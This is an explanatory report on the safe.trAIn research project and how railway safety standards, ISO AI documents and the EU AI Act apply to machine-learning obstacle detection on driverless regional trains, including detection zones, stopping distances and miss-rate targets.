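# Safety argumentation for machine-learning obstacle detection in driverless trains

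## Why a driverless regional train needs an obstacle detector and a safety case

A driverless train on an open railway line has to notice people and objects on the track ahead, a task that railways have always left to a person in the cab. Engineers expect to do this with machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before such a train may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that the obstacle detector is safe enough, but the railway industry has no settled way to do that for a learned component. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025, tried to develop one, and its partners have since published their final reports.

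### From the metro to the open line

Railway engineers rank train automation by Grade of Automation (GoA), from 0 to 4. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account of the project by one of its research institutes, describes the levels. At GoA0 a driver runs the train by sight, without automation. At GoA1 the driver still starts and stops the train and operates the doors, with technical help in a few situations such as braking. At GoA2 the train runs itself from one stop to the next, but the driver starts it from each stop and operates the doors. At GoA3 there is no driver, but an attendant on board looks after the doors and can take over the driving. At GoA4 no staff are needed aboard, and a control centre can intervene remotely.

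In *safe.trAIn*, a conference talk by a Siemens engineer, Zeller (2025) explains that the driver looks out for obstructions up to GoA2, and a technical system has to do so from GoA3 upwards. Most of the GoA2 equipment carries over, but the train also needs additions, including a perception system (sensors, and software that interprets what they record), a digital map and a link to a remote control centre. Zeller identifies obstacle detection in a natural environment as the key technical challenge among these additions.

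Driverless metros have run for more than ten years without facing that challenge. Siemens Mobility's final report on the project, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), points out that they work in controlled, closed surroundings. Where operators use walls, fences or platform doors to keep people and objects off the rails, a train hardly needs to look for them. A regional line runs through woods and villages and over level crossings. Trees fall on it, slopes slide onto it and people walk across it, and putting a whole regional network in a tunnel is not a realistic option.

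In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) reports knowing of no obstacle detection system that fully takes over this part of the driver's work. Development has continued since then. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2026) describes AutomatedTrain, a project that received about €42 million in federal funding and fitted two trains with sensors so that they can detect obstacles and react to them. Its driverless runs are for dispatching and parking trains, a narrower job than regional passenger service.

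The pressure to automate comes largely from a shortage of drivers. Deine Bahn (2025), a German railway magazine, reports that just under two per cent of all trains were cancelled in 2023 for lack of staff, even though the number of drivers had grown by 45 per cent in ten years. The other motive is climate policy, because Germany wants more people to travel by train. Running more trains on the existing tracks is quicker than building new lines, which take 20 to 30 years from planning to opening, according to *Digitalization and automation for driverless regional trains*, the Siemens press release that announced safe.trAIn.

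### What the driver does, and why ordinary automation falls short

Deutsche Bahn's operating rule 408.2341, which Meller and colleagues quote, requires the driver at the head of a train to watch the line, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead wire, and to look out for irregularities that could endanger the train. Under the current edition of the operating rules, *Fahrdienstvorschrift* (Dederichs, 2025), a signaller can also use a written order to make a driver proceed on sight, inspect a section of track for a stated reason and report the result.

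The quoted duty does not specify how large an irregularity must be to count, or the distance at which the driver must see it. It can leave these out because a trained driver knows that a plastic bag on the rails is harmless and a boulder is not. Meller and colleagues point out that the present rules rest on judgement and common sense, and that someone has to turn them into explicit numbers before a machine can take over.

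Conventional automation, which connects sensors to hand-written logic, works well where engineers can specify in advance which readings signal danger. An axle counter registers that a train has entered a section, and a door contact registers that a door is open. It is much harder to specify what a person looks like in a camera image, because the image changes with clothing, posture, distance, light, weather and anything blocking the view. A laser scanner can detect a solid object ahead without machine learning, but a train that brakes for every bush and signal post beside the line would be unusable. Meller and colleagues therefore ask for high availability as well as safety. The system has to classify what it detects, and the project's engineers thought this made machine learning unavoidable.

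Zeller presents the need for machine learning as an assumption about the state of the art and cites no experiment in which a conventional system failed at the task. The project's design included a detector without machine learning as one of its channels, so the assumption concerns the task as a whole. It is reasonable, because learned image recognition has far surpassed hand-written methods, but everything that follows about safety cases for neural networks depends on it. If someone built an adequate detector by conventional means, most of the difficulty would disappear.

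### Safety case, integrity level and assessor

Before a railway can put a safety function into service, the manufacturer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Good trial results alone are not enough. The main claim might be that the detector misses dangerous obstacles rarely enough on certain lines in certain weather. Narrower claims support it, and these are backed by test reports, failure analyses and records of how the developers worked. The European standard EN 50129 prescribes the form of a safety case for railway signalling electronics, and safe.trAIn used the standard as the basis for its detector.

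An assessor independent of the developer then judges the argument. In safe.trAIn, this was the job of three TÜV companies, which belong to Germany's technical inspection organisations. Röhrig describes the work as checking whether the system meets its requirements, whether the methods of proof are suitable, and whether the evidence is sound enough to follow and rely on.

How strict all this must be depends on the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), a class from 1 to 4 that sets how reliably a safety function must work and how strictly developers must build it. The development requirements exist because of software. Engineers can count how often relays fail as they wear out, but software fails because of mistakes that are there from the first day and take effect whenever an input triggers them. Railway standards therefore call for a written specification, code reviews and tests against the specification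 to keep mistakes out, with more of this work at higher levels.

### Why a learned detector has no specification to check

These detectors are built with supervised learning. Developers collect many sensor recordings, usually camera images, and people label each one with the correct answer, such as where a person or the track is. A neural network calculates an answer from an image's pixel values, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. The developers write this program, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network uses to tell a person from a post. After training, the developers freeze the weights and run the network on new images.

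A conventional function might brake the train when it exceeds the permitted speed by more than 5 km/h. A reviewer can read the code against this requirement and check that the program compares the right two numbers and uses the right threshold. The same review doesn't work for a neural network that must detect a person on the track. No document specifies which arrangements of grey pixels show, for example, a track worker crouching in the rain, half hidden by a mast, and a reviewer would learn nothing from reading the network's millions of weights. The network may therefore miss the worker even if the code that does its arithmetic is free of error.

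Tighter requirements make the desired result testable. Meller and colleagues list the kind of question the project had to answer, such as at what distance the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. But the answers don't specify how the system should get from pixels to that result, which a code reviewer would need to know.

Developers must therefore rely mostly on testing. Röhrig argues that they can't prevent faults in learned systems or find them by analysis the way they do with ordinary software, and that only targeted tests reveal them. But tests of any complex system leave some situations untried. Zeller describes the resulting mismatch in the safety case. The required safety integrity level (SIL) is the same whatever technology a manufacturer uses, but machine learning produces scores on data sets, and no standard contains an accepted method for deriving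 a SIL from such scores. In his slide on the subject, he questions whether these scores are really "evidence", and for what.

### The safe.trAIn project

Safe.trAIn set out to answer that question for one example, a regional train at GoA3 or GoA4. Siemens gives the total budget as about €23 million, subsidised by the German economics ministry. Fraunhofer IKS's project page, *safe.trAIn*, gives the same sum as the ministry's contribution. Siemens' description is more likely to be right, because companies in such German research programmes normally pay part of the cost.

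The detector had two use cases. One was to find people on the track, including workers, trespassers and playing children. The other was to find objects heavy enough to hurt the passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks, vehicles and landslides. Meller and colleagues derive both from the driver's present duties. Zeller ties only the protection of the train and its passengers to the existing rules, and says protecting people on the track is probably necessary for the public to accept driverless trains. Rule 408.2341 fits his reading better, because it refers to irregularities that could endanger *the train*.

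The partners split the work into five technical packages, with project management as a sixth:

1. requirements for the safety case, including a survey of existing standards;
2. methods and measures for testing machine learning;
3. the safety architecture, a prototype detector and the concept for the safety case;
4. a virtual test field, meaning a simulated environment for tests, and the assessment of the safety case concept;
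5. standardisation and publicity.

The partners worked through the packages in repeated rounds, without finishing one before starting the next. The first round covered only people on the track in ideal conditions, because data and expertise from the car industry were already available. The partners added large obstacles in the second half of the project, after working out what counts as a large object and where to get data on it.

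| Role | Partners |
|---|---|
| Coordination and railway engineering | Siemens AG, Siemens Mobility |
| Technology companies | BIT Technology Solutions, bridgefield, Edge Case Research, ITQ, Merantix Labs, SETLabs Research |
| Research | Fraunhofer (institutes IKS and IAIS), Hochschule Düsseldorf, Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg |
| Assessment | TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD |
| Standardisation | DIN, VDE |

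That makes 16 organisations. Several accounts give 17, partly because Fraunhofer took part with two institutes. The title page of *safe.trAIn*, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, shows that the two were a single grant recipient. Röhrig counts Fraunhofer once, for a total of 16, while Meller and colleagues count the institutes separately and get 17. Siemens' press release also announces 17 partners but names these 16, plus the Federal Office for Information Security as an associate. Siemens may have counted that office as the seventeenth.

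The project was planned to take 36 months and finish at the end of 2024, but it took 39 and closed on 31 March 2025. The extension brought no additional money. Meller and colleagues attribute the delay to the project's complexity, the late delivery of test data and the extra time spent on a standardisation document. That document covers how to describe a train's Operational Design Domain (ODD), the track, weather, light, speed and traffic conditions in which the system is meant to work. Röhrig names only the missing test data, and adds that it delayed the final version of the safety case, so the assessors could begin their trial assessment only near the end of the project.

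The project aimed to reach between level 4, a laboratory version, and level 6, a prototype, on the usual nine-level scale of technology readiness, and was not meant to deliver a train ready for approval. It started at level 2 or 3, an idea with some proof that it functions. Because test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange, the partners planned to draw their evidence from the virtual test field. They aimed for a safety case concept detailed enough for an assessor to judge whether the approach could work. Meller and colleagues say they did not seek a complete safety case covering every necessary property.

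## Applying EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 to a learned component

Three European standards cover most of what a manufacturer must do before a safety-related electronic system may run on a railway. EN 50126 sets out the lifecycle of the whole system, from first concept to scrapping, which yields the requirements and a safety integrity level (SIL). EN 50128, which gained a successor, EN 50716, in 2023, governs the software, and the SIL determines how strictly the software team must work. EN 50129 prescribes the safety case, which collects the evidence. A trained network fits EN 50126 fairly well but fits the software and safety case standards badly.

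### EN 50126: from hazards to requirements

EN 50126 divides a railway system's life into twelve phases. Engineers first define the system and its surroundings, analyse the risks, write requirements and divide them among the subsystems. They then design, manufacture and integrate the parts, validate the whole system and submit it for acceptance. The last two phases cover operation with maintenance, and decommissioning. Each phase produces documents that the next one builds on, so an assessor can trace a hazard from the risk analysis to the part that controls it, and back through the tests.

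The risk analysis hardly depends on the technology used to detect obstacles, because a fallen tree derails a train in the same way whether a driver or a neural network failed to detect it. Röhrig concludes from the project's survey of standards that EN 50126, EN 50129 and the Common Safety Method (the EU's procedure for judging the risk of changes to a railway) apply unchanged to the functions of the complete vehicle, even if some components use machine learning. Developers therefore don't need a separate definition of acceptable risk for AI.

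A learned component first causes difficulty when engineers divide the system's requirements among its parts. In a conventional subsystem, they can keep dividing until each part has a task small enough to specify completely, such as comparing a measured speed with a limit. In the obstacle detector, they can still set separate requirements for finding the track and finding people. They cannot divide the requirements further within the network that finds people, because its developers gave no layer a task of its own that a tester could check against a written requirement.

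EN 50126 also has no phase for collecting and labelling data, although the data shape a network's behaviour much as a design document shapes a program. Leaving snow out of the training images can have the same effect as forgetting a requirement. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, a conference paper on the project's lessons, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note that neither EN 50126 nor IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, yet covers the development of machine-learning models. They add that an open railway line is hard to specify in advance and keeps changing during the life of the train, so developers have to train and test repeatedly. The project responded with the safe MLOps process, which keeps the EN 50126 lifecycle and links it to a second one for data and training.

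### EN 50128 and EN 50716: techniques graded by SIL

The annex to EN 50128 has tables of techniques for each stage of the work, including requirements, architecture, coding and testing, and grades each technique at each SIL. The grades are mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way (a dash) and not recommended (NR). Formal proof, for example, ranks higher at SIL 3 and 4 than at SIL 1 and 2. The team picks a combination of techniques that satisfies the tables for its level and gives reasons for omitting any highly recommended technique. An assessor then checks the choice and whether the team followed it.

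EN 50716 merges EN 50128 with EN 50657, the equivalent standard for software on board trains, and keeps the graded tables. It came out in November 2023, while safe.trAIn was under way, and the German edition followed in September 2024.

A detector contains two things that these standards would treat as software. One is the program that carries out the network's arithmetic, which reviewers can check like any other code. The other is the set of weights, and here several of the usual techniques lose their purpose:

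- **Tracing.** A team must be able to link each requirement to the part of the design and code that fulfils it. No particular weight fulfils the requirement to detect a crouching person, and most weights contribute a little to every answer.
- **Modular design.** Programmers split software into modules so that they can review each one alone and keep a mistake from spreading. Training adjusts all the weights together, which gives a reviewer no such boundaries.
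- **Test coverage.** Testers measure how many of a program's statements their tests have executed, because a statement that never ran may hide a mistake. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single picture can therefore execute practically every statement, and the resulting score of nearly 100 per cent reveals nothing about the next picture.
- **Boundary values.** If a train must brake at 5 km/h above the limit, a tester tries speeds just below and just above that value, since the program's behaviour changes there. Nobody knows in advance where a network's answer changes from "person" to "no person", and the change may depend on details that a human viewer would not notice.

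Treating the weights as configuration data might be one way around this, but checking the data would not replace checking the function. EN 50128 has a separate clause for configuration data because railways often install the same signalling program at many stations and load a different track layout at each. An engineer can compare an entry in a track layout with the actual station, but an individual weight doesn't correspond to anything they could inspect.

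The committee behind EN 50716 took an explicit position on the matter. Annex C, as Röhrig quotes it, describes machine learning as a field still under development. It acknowledges considerable research into verifying and validating such applications, but finds no generally accepted and proven way of doing so. Table A.3 of the standard, which lists techniques for software architecture, draws the consequence:

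| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

Basic integrity is the class below SIL 1, for functions with little effect on safety, and the standard leaves the choice to developers there. The old EN 50128 already listed artificial intelligence as not recommended (NR), but only for programs that correct faults automatically. The new entry covers all artificial intelligence and applies to the obstacle detector, for which safe.trAIn set a target of SIL 2.

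A developer may use a technique marked NR, but according to Röhrig this requires a justification that is specific to the application and that others can follow. Justifying the one entry in Table A.3 is not enough, because a learned component would also fail to meet many other clauses that require certain activities and documents. As the four techniques above show, a team could obtain an exception for the table entry and still have no module specifications to hand over and no meaningful coverage report. The team has to replace much of the evidence that EN 50716 expects with evidence of another kind, and show that the replacement is as good.

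The committee's reasoning seems to describe the state of practice accurately. But a technique becomes established practice when engineers use it in approved systems, and the NR entry discourages them from trying. Röhrig wrote in September 2025 that EN 50716 seems to have strengthened the industry's reservations about machine learning, and reported no significant progress by others on safety-critical uses in railways during the project.

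### More than 80 documents and no recipe

The project began with a survey that looked for a method in other industries' standards, in case the railway's own software standard offered none. DIN, DKE (the German commission for electrotechnical standards), Siemens and the TÜV companies did most of this work, which TÜV Rheinland led. Meller and colleagues report that the partners found more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources with advice on processes, methods or tools that might serve for safety functions using AI. For most of these, the partners found too little reliable experience to recommend how to apply them at a given SIL.

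ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, was the document closest to the problem. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The second arrangement is attractive where it works, because the AI then needs no safety case of its own. For example, a robot arm under AI control can operate inside a light curtain that cuts the power when somebody reaches in. An obstacle detector on an open line has no such guard, since a conventional device able to catch all its mistakes would make the learned detector unnecessary.

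TR 5469 classifies applications by usage level and technology class. Usage levels, from A to D, describe how close the AI is to the safety function. A system that can brake a train, or fail to, without a human decision belongs in the top level, A1. Technology classes describe how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I. They do not suffice for Class II, but engineers can identify further methods that close the gap. For Class III, no such methods are known. Deciding whether the detector belongs in Class II or III is harder than assigning its usage level, because it depends on whether adequate methods exist, which safe.trAIn was investigating.

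TR 5469 identifies a major challenge when a model's parameters are too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. Meller and colleagues concluded from it that developers should break the "black box" into smaller parts, verify each one separately, use traditional safety methods wherever these work and leave as little complexity as possible to machine learning. This advice is sound and shaped the project's architecture, but it only reduces the problem, because some part of the system must still determine whether a patch of pixels shows a person.

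TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements for a developer to meet or an assessor to check. ISO and IEC have since worked on a follow-up, the technical specification TS 22440, whose first part is meant to contain requirements. A railway committee would still have to decide how these requirements relate to EN 50716.

Car makers have gone further with ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It was published in December 2024, when safe.trAIn had less than four months left. Zeller and Schnitzer describe its AI safety lifecycle, which runs from choosing an AI approach through specifying and collecting data to safety analysis and then verification and validation. Developers build an assurance argument from the evidence these phases produce. The document helps them organise that argument, but it does not specify safety requirements that the AI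 must fulfil, so it leaves open how good the results must be.

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a cross-industry German application rule for the trustworthiness of autonomous and cognitive systems. Its six parts, published between June 2021 and October 2023, cover terminology, management, development at three levels (the overall solution, the system and the technology) and the period after release. Röhrig names it, along with TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, as a possible source of measures for a developer who uses machine learning despite EN 50716. None of the three provides a general package of measures that would achieve a particular SIL, because machine learning is too immature. The developer must therefore show in each case that the chosen measures are effective enough for the required level.

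Other documents helped with single questions:

- ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken. A camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky is a standard kind of example. The idea suits the train detector very well, but Zeller and Schnitzer caution that the railway's certification requirements differ from those for cars.
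- The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality. It offers measures of quality and a process for managing it over the life of a data set. Meller and colleagues conclude that a project must itself work out which qualities matter for safety, and how much.
- ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, from 2020, is a guide to testing AI-based systems. Zeller quotes its finding that the AI frameworks then available were "not qualified for use on the development of safety-related systems". This concerns the tools that train a network, whose qualification safe.trAIn left aside.
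- The European aviation regulator EASA has published guidance for machine learning at its levels 1 and 2, where the software assists a human or works with one. Röhrig argues that acceptance criteria from there, or from driver assistance in cars, do not carry over directly, because the train's detector has to replace the driver completely.

The lack of a recipe is only partly specific to AI, because no one has measured how many dangerous mistakes a SIL 2 team avoids by following the tables of EN 50128 for conventional software. Engineers trust the tables because of long experience with systems built that way, and machine learning has no comparable record on railways. However, testers can show a detector thousands of people and count how many it misses, which is a kind of evidence that ordinary software seldom allows. Whether that count can make up for the missing experience depends on how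 many test scenes there are and how well they represent the real line.

### EN 50129 and the extra Section 2½

The partners saw no complete alternative to EN 50129, so they decided to keep it as the framework and add current methods from AI research where it fell short. Meller and colleagues justify this by the general purpose of the railway standards. The developer of any system has to prevent mistakes during development, find the remaining ones by verification and validation, and detect and control faults in operation. These tasks are still necessary with AI, although they are harder.

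A safety case under EN 50129 defines the system, reports on quality management and safety management, presents the technical evidence, refers to related safety cases and draws a conclusion. Most of the difficulty lies in the technical evidence, which the standard calls the Technical Safety Report. It has six sections:

1. an introduction to the design;
2. assurance that the system functions correctly;
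3. effects of faults;
4. operation under external influences, such as heat or vibration;
5. conditions that the operator must observe to keep the system safe;
6. safety qualification tests.

In Section 2, the developer shows that the system meets its requirements when nothing is broken. In Section 3, the developer shows that it stays safe when something breaks, for instance when a memory chip fails or a wire comes loose.

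A network that overlooks a person fits neither section. Its hardware works and its program calculates correctly, so there is no fault to analyse in Section 3. But the developer cannot claim in Section 2 that the network functions correctly, because tests have shown that it does not. Röhrig concludes that the classical methods of Section 2 for avoiding faults and proving correct function are insufficient for machine learning.

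When a test reveals a dangerous mistake in ordinary software, programmers can usually find the faulty line, correct it and repeat the test. Section 2 can then report a correct function. If tests show that a network misses people crouching beside a mast at dusk, developers can add images of such scenes and train it again. The network may then detect these people but start to miss children in bright sunlight, because the training changed weights on which both answers depend. According to Röhrig, when dangerous faults remain after testing, the reason is often that developers have only limited means of changing how the network or its training works without causing unwanted side effects.

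The partners therefore added a section to the Technical Safety Report and called it "Section 2½". According to Röhrig, it covers the uncertainties typical of machine learning, and especially dangerous malfunctions that tests revealed but the developers could not remove. Its place between Sections 2 and 3 is apt because these malfunctions are design faults, as in Section 2, but the developers have to accept them, as in Section 3.

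After documenting a fault, the developer still has to show that it is acceptable. The developer could use the conditions in Section 5 to keep the train out of situations in which the fault occurs, or to slow it down there. A second detection channel might also compensate for the fault. Otherwise the developer has to argue that the fault is rare enough, which is the weakest part of the approach. Röhrig regards estimating the error rate in operation from the error rate in tests as an open problem, because the tests were limited in number and may not have been representative.

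An average miss rate can also hide a fault that affects one group of people. The project allowed the system to miss one dangerous obstacle in a hundred. If people crouching at dusk made up one per cent of all the people on the track, a detector could miss every one of them and still meet the target by finding everybody else. A track worker who crouches at dusk would then have no protection. Section 2½ requires developers to name such faults individually, which can bring them to an assessor's attention. This seems to be its main merit, though it only works for faults that somebody has found.

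Besides Section 2½, Meller and colleagues list three additions to the safety case for the whole system: AI-specific material, the results of separate safety cases for the components, and a new annex table of the steps required in each phase of an AI component's life. The system case follows the chapters of EN 50129, while the component cases form a second tier below it. Each component case starts from the project's list of AI safety concerns, such as wrong labels or weak robustness, and shows how the developers dealt with each concern using Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram of claims and evidence. The result becomes one piece of evidence among several in the system case. EN 50129 already allows a safety case to rely on others, so only the content of the component cases is new.

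Meller and colleagues also concede that the whole case has to cope with more uncertainty than usual and uses "relative" rather than absolute evidence. A conventional test report might state that a function passed all its specified tests, whereas a report on a learned component states how often the component was right on a certain collection of images. The reader has to judge how good that collection is as evidence.

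The assessor's task changes as a result. TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, another of the assessors' final reports, observes that the work involves less checking of conformity with rules and more individual expert judgement. In the summary sheet to *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig and Walter (2025) write that EN 50126 and EN 50129 need specific additions for AI, including special sections on its uncertainties. This fits with Röhrig's view that the system-level rules apply unchanged, because the rules still determine what the developer has to prove, while the additions concern the form and content of the proof.

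So far the additions exist only in safe.trAIn's safety case, and EN 50129 contains no Section 2½. Röhrig doubts that the approach can be standardised soon, because the partners tailored it closely to their application and limited it to the parts of the safety case they could check. Future developers would have to build their own argument and have it assessed individually.

### Where EN 61508 comes in

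Meller and colleagues base the safety case on EN 50129 in most of their report, but in the requirements chapter they record a decision to carry it out according to EN 61508. EN 61508 is the European edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for industrial electrical and electronic systems. The railway standards apply the same basic ideas to rail, so the two approaches are compatible in principle, though they express a SIL differently.

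The railway standards tie each safety integrity level (SIL) to a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For SIL 2, the rate is between one failure in ten million hours and one in a million. An hourly rate suits a signalling system, which must work correctly all the time, but an obstacle detector is needed only when there is an obstacle, which is rare on a regional line. EN 61508 has a second scale, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. For SIL 2, the PFD is between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

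Safe.trAIn set its target as a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand and equated that with SIL 2. It had to use the scale in EN 61508 to do this, because the railway standards have no equivalent. Most plausibly, then, Safe.trAIn took its measure of success from EN 61508 and the structure of its argument from EN 50129. This combination is workable, but the developer would also have to explain to an assessor used to EN 50129 why a SIL based on probability of failure on demand should count as the same SIL in a railway safety case.

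### A shared vocabulary

The project published two specifications of its own, including one on terminology. The partners had reason to want a shared vocabulary, because railway engineers and machine-learning developers use "validation" differently. To a railway engineer, it means confirming that a finished system is fit for its intended use, whereas a machine-learning developer uses a validation set, a portion of the data, to choose between versions of a network during development. A developer who reports good results "on the validation data" may therefore be claiming far less than an assessor understands.

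DIN DKE SPEC 99002, "Terminology – AI in railway applications", defines terms for manufacturers, operators, assessors, approval bodies and researchers. Siemens Mobility initiated it and TÜV Rheinland led the working group, which finished at the end of 2024. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025), the press release for both specifications, presents them as milestones on the way to fully automated trains and says their results will feed into international standards. That description is generous to SPEC 99002, which, as Meller and colleagues state, sets no technical requirements for algorithms or test methods. A DIN SPEC also needs less consensus than a full standard. SPEC 99002 removes one source of misunderstanding but does not change the NR entries in EN 50716.

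### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Law could in principle supply the requirements that the standards lack. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets detailed duties for high-risk AI systems, and Zeller's overview of the project's challenges lists driverless trains as a high-risk application under the Act. Meller and colleagues write that the Act's requirements on transparency, traceability and risk management must be incorporated directly into the development and approval of such systems.

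The text of the Act supports them less than this suggests. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The duties for high-risk systems apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on machinery, lifts and medical devices. Section B contains the laws on cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways, including Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system. Under Article 2(2), essentially the only parts of the Act that apply to Section B products are the classification itself, the articles that amend the sectoral laws, and the provision for a later review.

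An obstacle detector on a regional train can therefore count as high-risk without the Act's duties for high-risk systems binding its manufacturer directly. Those duties can take effect only indirectly, through railway rules. Article 106 adds a paragraph to the railway directive requiring the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components under that directive. The most important of these rules are the technical specifications for interoperability, which trains must meet throughout the EU.

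These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some resemble work that safe.trAIn did anyway, such as its work on training data quality. Human oversight could be harder to provide on a train with no staff on board. The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom, and the Act gives no figure for how many people a detector may miss.

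In 2026 the EU institutions debated whether to treat more products this way. A March paper by TÜV AI.Lab (2026) describes a proposed "sector exit" that would take high-risk AI in certain products out of the Act and leave it entirely to each sector's laws. The European Parliament argued that those laws already contain sufficient requirements for AI, but the Council and the Commission did not share this view. Railways have been close to this position since the Act was adopted, and their example counts against the Parliament's argument. The sector has thorough general safety rules, but the most specific guidance on machine learning in its software standard is advice not to use it.

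## Which obstacles must be found, where, and how many may be missed

A driver must look out for irregularities that could endanger the train, but nobody can test a machine against that wording. Before the safe.trAIn partners could limit how many obstacles the detector may miss, they had to decide which objects count as obstacles, where they count, and in what light, weather and traffic the detector has to find them.

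### From a driver's duty to a list of objects

The requirements start from the project's two use cases, people on the track and objects heavy enough to hurt the passengers. "Heavy obstacle" is the harder term to define. Zeller's examples range from rocks to other trains and flooding, which have no common shape and are grouped only by what a collision would do to the train. A camera doesn't record weight, and a block of concrete can look much like a block of polystyrene. The developers therefore have to define heavy obstacles by visible properties, such as "any object above a certain size", and accept that the train will sometimes brake for light objects.

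Meller and colleagues sort what the detector may encounter into classes such as people, animals, other road users, and landmarks and other static objects. The railway operator then draws up a black list of objects the train must react to and a white list of objects it can ignore. An operator might blacklist cows and whitelist pigeons, for example.

A human driver decides case by case which objects to brake for, but the operator of a driverless train has to decide before the train runs. The operator also needs a rule for things that are on neither the white list of harmless objects nor the black list of dangerous ones, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. The train can brake for everything that is not on the white list, which means stopping for many harmless things, or only for objects on the black list, in which case it will drive into any dangerous object that nobody thought of.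 The first rule suits a safety function better, but it makes the white list part of the safety argument. For example, an operator who adds bushes to the list has to show that the detector will not mistake a crouching person for a bush.

The lists also affect measured safety. The miss rate covers only objects for which the train should have reacted, so an operator who removes a hard-to-see object from the black list lowers the miss rate without improving the detector.

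Size, distance and lighting belong in the same requirement because they affect detection together. At 600 m, a person half a metre wide fills an angle of about 0.05 degrees. A camera with 4,000 pixels across a 30-degree view would show this person about six pixels wide, which leaves a network little to recognise. Brightness matters mainly for the camera, while reflectivity matters for the laser scanner, which sends out pulses of light and times their return. A track worker's reflective vest returns a strong pulse, and a wet, dark tree trunk returns a weak one. If the requirement specified only a distance, a developer could test with the vest and leave out the trunk.

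*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists typical safety goals for such a system. It should recognise dangerous objects in the space the train passes through, and people who are in that space or close enough for the suction of the passing train to endanger them. It should also avoid unjustified emergency braking. These goals can conflict, because making the detector more sensitive can reduce misses but usually causes more unjustified braking.

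### Three zones ahead of the train

The same object can be dangerous or harmless depending on where it is, so the project divided the area ahead of the train into three zones. Meller and colleagues define the zones by their position relative to the clearance gauge, the outline around the track that must stay free for the train to pass.

| Zone | Position | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The largest area, around and ahead of the train | Identifies and follows objects without reacting immediately |
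| Warning | Close to the clearance gauge | Prepares precautions or a switch to emergency procedures |
| Danger | Nearest to the gauge or overlapping it | Reacts at once to prevent a collision |

According to the description, any object that enters the danger zone triggers an immediate reaction. Taken literally, this conflicts with the white list, because a plastic bag between the rails would stop the train. The rules are consistent only if the system classifies an object before it reacts. Safety then depends on correct classification in the danger zone, where a mistake does the most harm.

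To apply the zones, the system must also determine where its own track runs. On a double-track line, the centres of the tracks are typically about 4 m apart. If the system misjudges the direction of its track by half a degree, its danger zone is about 5 m out of place at a distance of 600 m and lies on the neighbouring track. The train would then brake for a worker on the neighbouring track and ignore one on its own, even if the person-detection network made no mistake.

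Zones can't account for every movement either. A train at 115 km/h covers 600 m in about 19 seconds, and a pedestrian can walk more than 25 m in that time. Someone well outside the danger zone when the system first detects them may be on the track when the train arrives. A human driver has the same problem, which matters when the driver's performance is the standard for the system.

### What a range of 600 metres allows

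TÜV NORD Systems gives the required detection range as 600 m, which the prototype did not yet reach. Whether 600 m is enough depends on the speed of the train. The distance it needs to stop is

*d = v · t + v² / (2a)*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The following figures assume a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 0.9 m/s².

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching an obstacle first detected at 600 m |
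|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | about 300 m | train has stopped |
| 100 km/h | about 460 m | train has stopped |
| 120 km/h | about 650 m | 34 km/h |
| 140 km/h | about 880 m | 81 km/h |
| 160 km/h | about 1,140 m | 112 km/h |

The highest speed from which the train can stop within 600 m is about 115 km/h. Reaction time has little effect on this limit, which would fall only to 109 km/h if the system took 3 seconds to react instead of 1. Deceleration matters more. On slippery rails that allow only 0.7 m/s², the limit is about 102 km/h. Even with strong emergency braking at 1.2 m/s², a train travelling at 160 km/h would need about 870 m to stop.

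A range of 600 m is therefore enough for many slower regional lines but not for a train at 160 km/h. Detection would still help at that speed, because braking would remove about half the collision energy. An operator could also limit driverless trains to 115 km/h, which would lengthen journeys. A manufacturer who claims that the train stops for obstacles has to state a maximum speed along with the range.

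The safety argument could claim only that the machine performs as well as a human driver, in which case it wouldn't have to stop the train in time for every obstacle. Drivers at 160 km/h often can't stop within the distance they can see, and railways accept this because signals, rather than the driver's sight, keep trains apart.

### The conditions in which the requirements apply

A requirement to detect a person at 600 m has to state the conditions in which it applies, since no camera can do this in thick fog. The project sets out these conditions in the Operational Design Domain (ODD). Meller and colleagues explain that in conditions the ODD restricts, the train has to slow down, a person has to supervise it, or fully automatic operation has to stop.

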